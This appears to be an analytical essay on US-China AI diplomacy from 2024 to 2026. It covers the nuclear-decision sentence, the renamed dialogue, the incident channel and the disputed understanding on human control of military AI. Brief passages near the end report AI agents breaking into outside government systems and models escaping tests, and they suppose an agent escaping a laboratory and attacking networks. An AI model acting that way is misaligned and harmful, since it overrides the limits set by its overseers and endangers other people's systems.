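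The two commitments were not the same, however. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves each side free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and planning, where mistakes could also lead to a nuclear launch. A Chinese general could therefore accept the sentence and reject the clause for reasons unrelated to status.

The sentence also required very little of either country. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022. The Party has always kept tight control over China's nuclear forces, and it is hard to imagine Xi letting a machine make the decision to use them. Unlike Japan in 1922, China gave up no weapons and no known plans.

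### "Two AI superpowers"

The two governments then stopped formal talks on AI risks for about two years, according to aisafetychina's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume them. It is unclear which government had been less willing to talk.

Both governments described the new dialogue in terms of rank. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the two countries major AI powers, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This recognition from the leading power meant more to a government that wants it than a vote in the General Assembly. Guo confirmed the dialogue before the White House had formally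 announced it.

Bessent also said the talks had a practical purpose, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release because it feared hackers would use it.

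Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the talks to have a broader agenda than in 2024 and suggested leaving chips to separate meetings. If Beijing followed this advice, it would give up a chance to trade cooperation on AI safety for better chips, at least in the same meetings.

Even so, expectations were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, thought the two sides might first try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

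Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, discussed AI in New York on 20 September. The US Trade Representative also took part. The official Chinese report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence, after the economic topics. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

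Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

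Neither side has published a definition of an incident. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Without such terms, an official who learns that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory is not obliged to call the other side, even though there is someone to call.

### A quarrel over the name

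The two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed, and the lists give their AI dialogue different names. On 22 September, Trump had announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement on the name.

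Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term "super intelligence" for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this (The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). A spokesperson said that China attached importance to the US position and respected its choice of term, and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

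China could have adopted the term without spending money or losing military advantage, so its refusal slightly supports the status account. A government that wants to be an equal has a reason not to take its vocabulary from the other side, especially three days after the other side invented it. But China also had a practical reason to refuse, since all its laws, standards and international proposals on the subject refer to AI, as does the name of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Specialists also do not use "superintelligence" for today's chatbots.

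The first item on China's list is an agreement to build a relationship "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Guo later applied these principles to the AI dialogue in particular, according to Yeni Şafak. The White House put "fair and reciprocal" in the title of its fact sheet. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" in a speech on 10 November.

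Neither American phrase includes "respect". The two governments may also mean different things by the words they share. When American officials talk of fairness and balance with China, they usually mean trade, whereas Chinese officials also mean the export controls. The two governments could agree on "fairness" without either having to change a tariff or an export rule.

China and the United States also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Guo presented it as a pathway to UN-centred global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. So China gained a regular meeting with its main rival but not American support for the wider order in which it wants a leading role.

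### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions no agreement on military AI.

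Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were going to set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, with Xi chairing, he had told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The two statements are compatible if Trump accepts rules made with China but not rules made by many countries.

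The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe the agreement in two ways. The first requires humans to be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, while the second says no "major military operation" may begin without a human being involved.

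The first version would rule out a drone that selects and attacks a target on its own, while the second would allow it if a person had launched the operation. The second version would also fit China's definition of an acceptable weapon, so China could agree to it without changing its policy.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since official summaries of such meetings are short and the Chinese one also left out chips. Perhaps Xi agreed to the principle but did not want to publish a limit on his own armed forces. Or Xi may have made only his general remark about human control, which Bessent then applied to weapons.

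The table shows how firmly the record supports each result of the talks.

| Result | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting (May 2024) | Candid talks on AI risk and safety | Useful talks, a protest against restrictions, and support for the UN | Separate summaries only |
| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Humans should control the decision to use them | The same | Yes, by both sides |
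| Dialogue (September 2026) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Yes, by both sides under different names |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | For SI incidents | For AI incidents | Yes, by both sides, without a definition of an incident |
| Guardrails (November 2026) | Trump and Xi will set up joint guardrails | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks | No agreed text |
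| Military decisions (November 2026) | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned | No; rests on Bessent's word |

### Has the dialogue met?

The Chinese list from September included a "next exchange" in November, so Beijing apparently counted the New York talks as the first. Yeni Şafak, however, reported that the first talks would be in November. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026), a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning on 8 October when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and she told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department.

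*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, also counts New York as the first round and reports that the two sides had confirmed the next one for 27 November. They were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The September exchange did take place, but as one item at a meeting about trade.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November, expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods would go beyond anything the two governments have published so far. It would be more a benefit than a sacrifice for China, where officials and companies have less experience of testing for dangerous abilities.

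### Parity without a costly limit

None of these talks has produced a limit that clearly requires China to give anything up. The sentence on nuclear weapons confirmed existing practice, and the incident channel has no published duties. The understanding Bessent described might restrict the Chinese armed forces, depending on which version is correct, but nobody can hold China to it until Beijing acknowledges it.

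A defender of the status account could answer that the United States has not really offered parity. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump, at his press conference, portrayed the two countries as the only leading players but ranked the United States first and China second. In the same article, the economist Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Bessent confirmed that he wanted American laboratories to stay ahead. On this argument, the recognition has been too partial for China to make concessions in return.

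The United States also has not publicly asked China to accept a limit on AI that would require a sacrifice. It has rejected binding international rules and proposed none of its own, so China has had no such limit to accept or refuse. The fact that China has made no sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence against the view that status drives its participation than it would be if the United States had proposed such a limit on equal terms.

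Nuclear talks come closer to testing how far equal standing leads, because the United States has asked China for them. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day, the first meeting of the three. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. China took part as one of three great powers, although the other two have far larger arsenals.

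China did not accept arms limits in return for its seat. Global Times described three-way negotiations as neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller. China has a real grievance, since equal percentage cuts would leave its arsenal smaller. But Japan accepted unequal naval limits in return for its seat. Since China did not accept limits, security seems to matter more to it than the status account predicts.

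The Shenzhen meeting is also relevant to whether an insult in one field can end cooperation in another, as it eventually did with Japan. The San Francisco declaration on secure AI and the new chip rule were both issued in the four days before the meeting. Yicai (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether the declaration would affect the meeting, Mao Ning criticized "closed and exclusive" circles but said only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting.

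The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi then greeted Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. Beijing's interest in preventing further export controls explains this welcome better than concern for its standing does, because a government that put its standing first would have had good reason to be colder. Japan's resentful reaction took years, though, so China may still react the same way.

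### Fear of accidents

Fear of the technology explains the subjects of the talks at least as well as status does. A state that wanted only to appear beside the United States could discuss almost anything. The two governments chose incidents, testing, non-state actors and human control, which all concern dangers that could hurt China regardless of its status. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics for later rounds.

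Events in 2026 made such fears more reasonable. Veja's report on Shenzhen, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, notes that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including Australian and American government sites. Six days before the New York talks, China's own standards committee published a risk framework that described models escaping from tests.

The fear does not depend on good relations. Brookings and Tsinghua University have led unofficial talks on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, an American participant, described the setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He thought political tensions between the two governments constantly hindered progress. Those tensions could include status rivalry, but they could also be about Taiwan or trade.

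Fear of accidents explains the slow pace less well. The two governments went about two years without formal talks, and in November they still had to settle how the incident channel would work. The channel also seems to have mattered more to Washington, which proposed the alert system, than to Beijing. If accidents were China's main concern, one would expect it to press for a definition of an incident and a telephone number before arguing about names.

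Liao has a similar worry about military AI. He expects commanders to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless there are clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. He also notes that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a conflict. Chinese and American officials could work through such scenarios in talks without revealing any weapon's design, and their armed forces would then know which mistakes they most need to warn each other about.

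A communication channel is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing chose to show its anger when a conversation might have reduced the danger. It may also refuse to use the AI channel if an incident happens during a dispute over Taiwan.

China would find it even harder to use the channel to report an accident of its own. If a model escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and began to attack foreign networks, a warning to Washington could limit the damage. But it would also embarrass a government that presents itself as a responsible AI power, and might reveal what its laboratories can do. China's interest in its standing would then conflict with its interest in safety, and the September agreement does not oblige it to put safety first.
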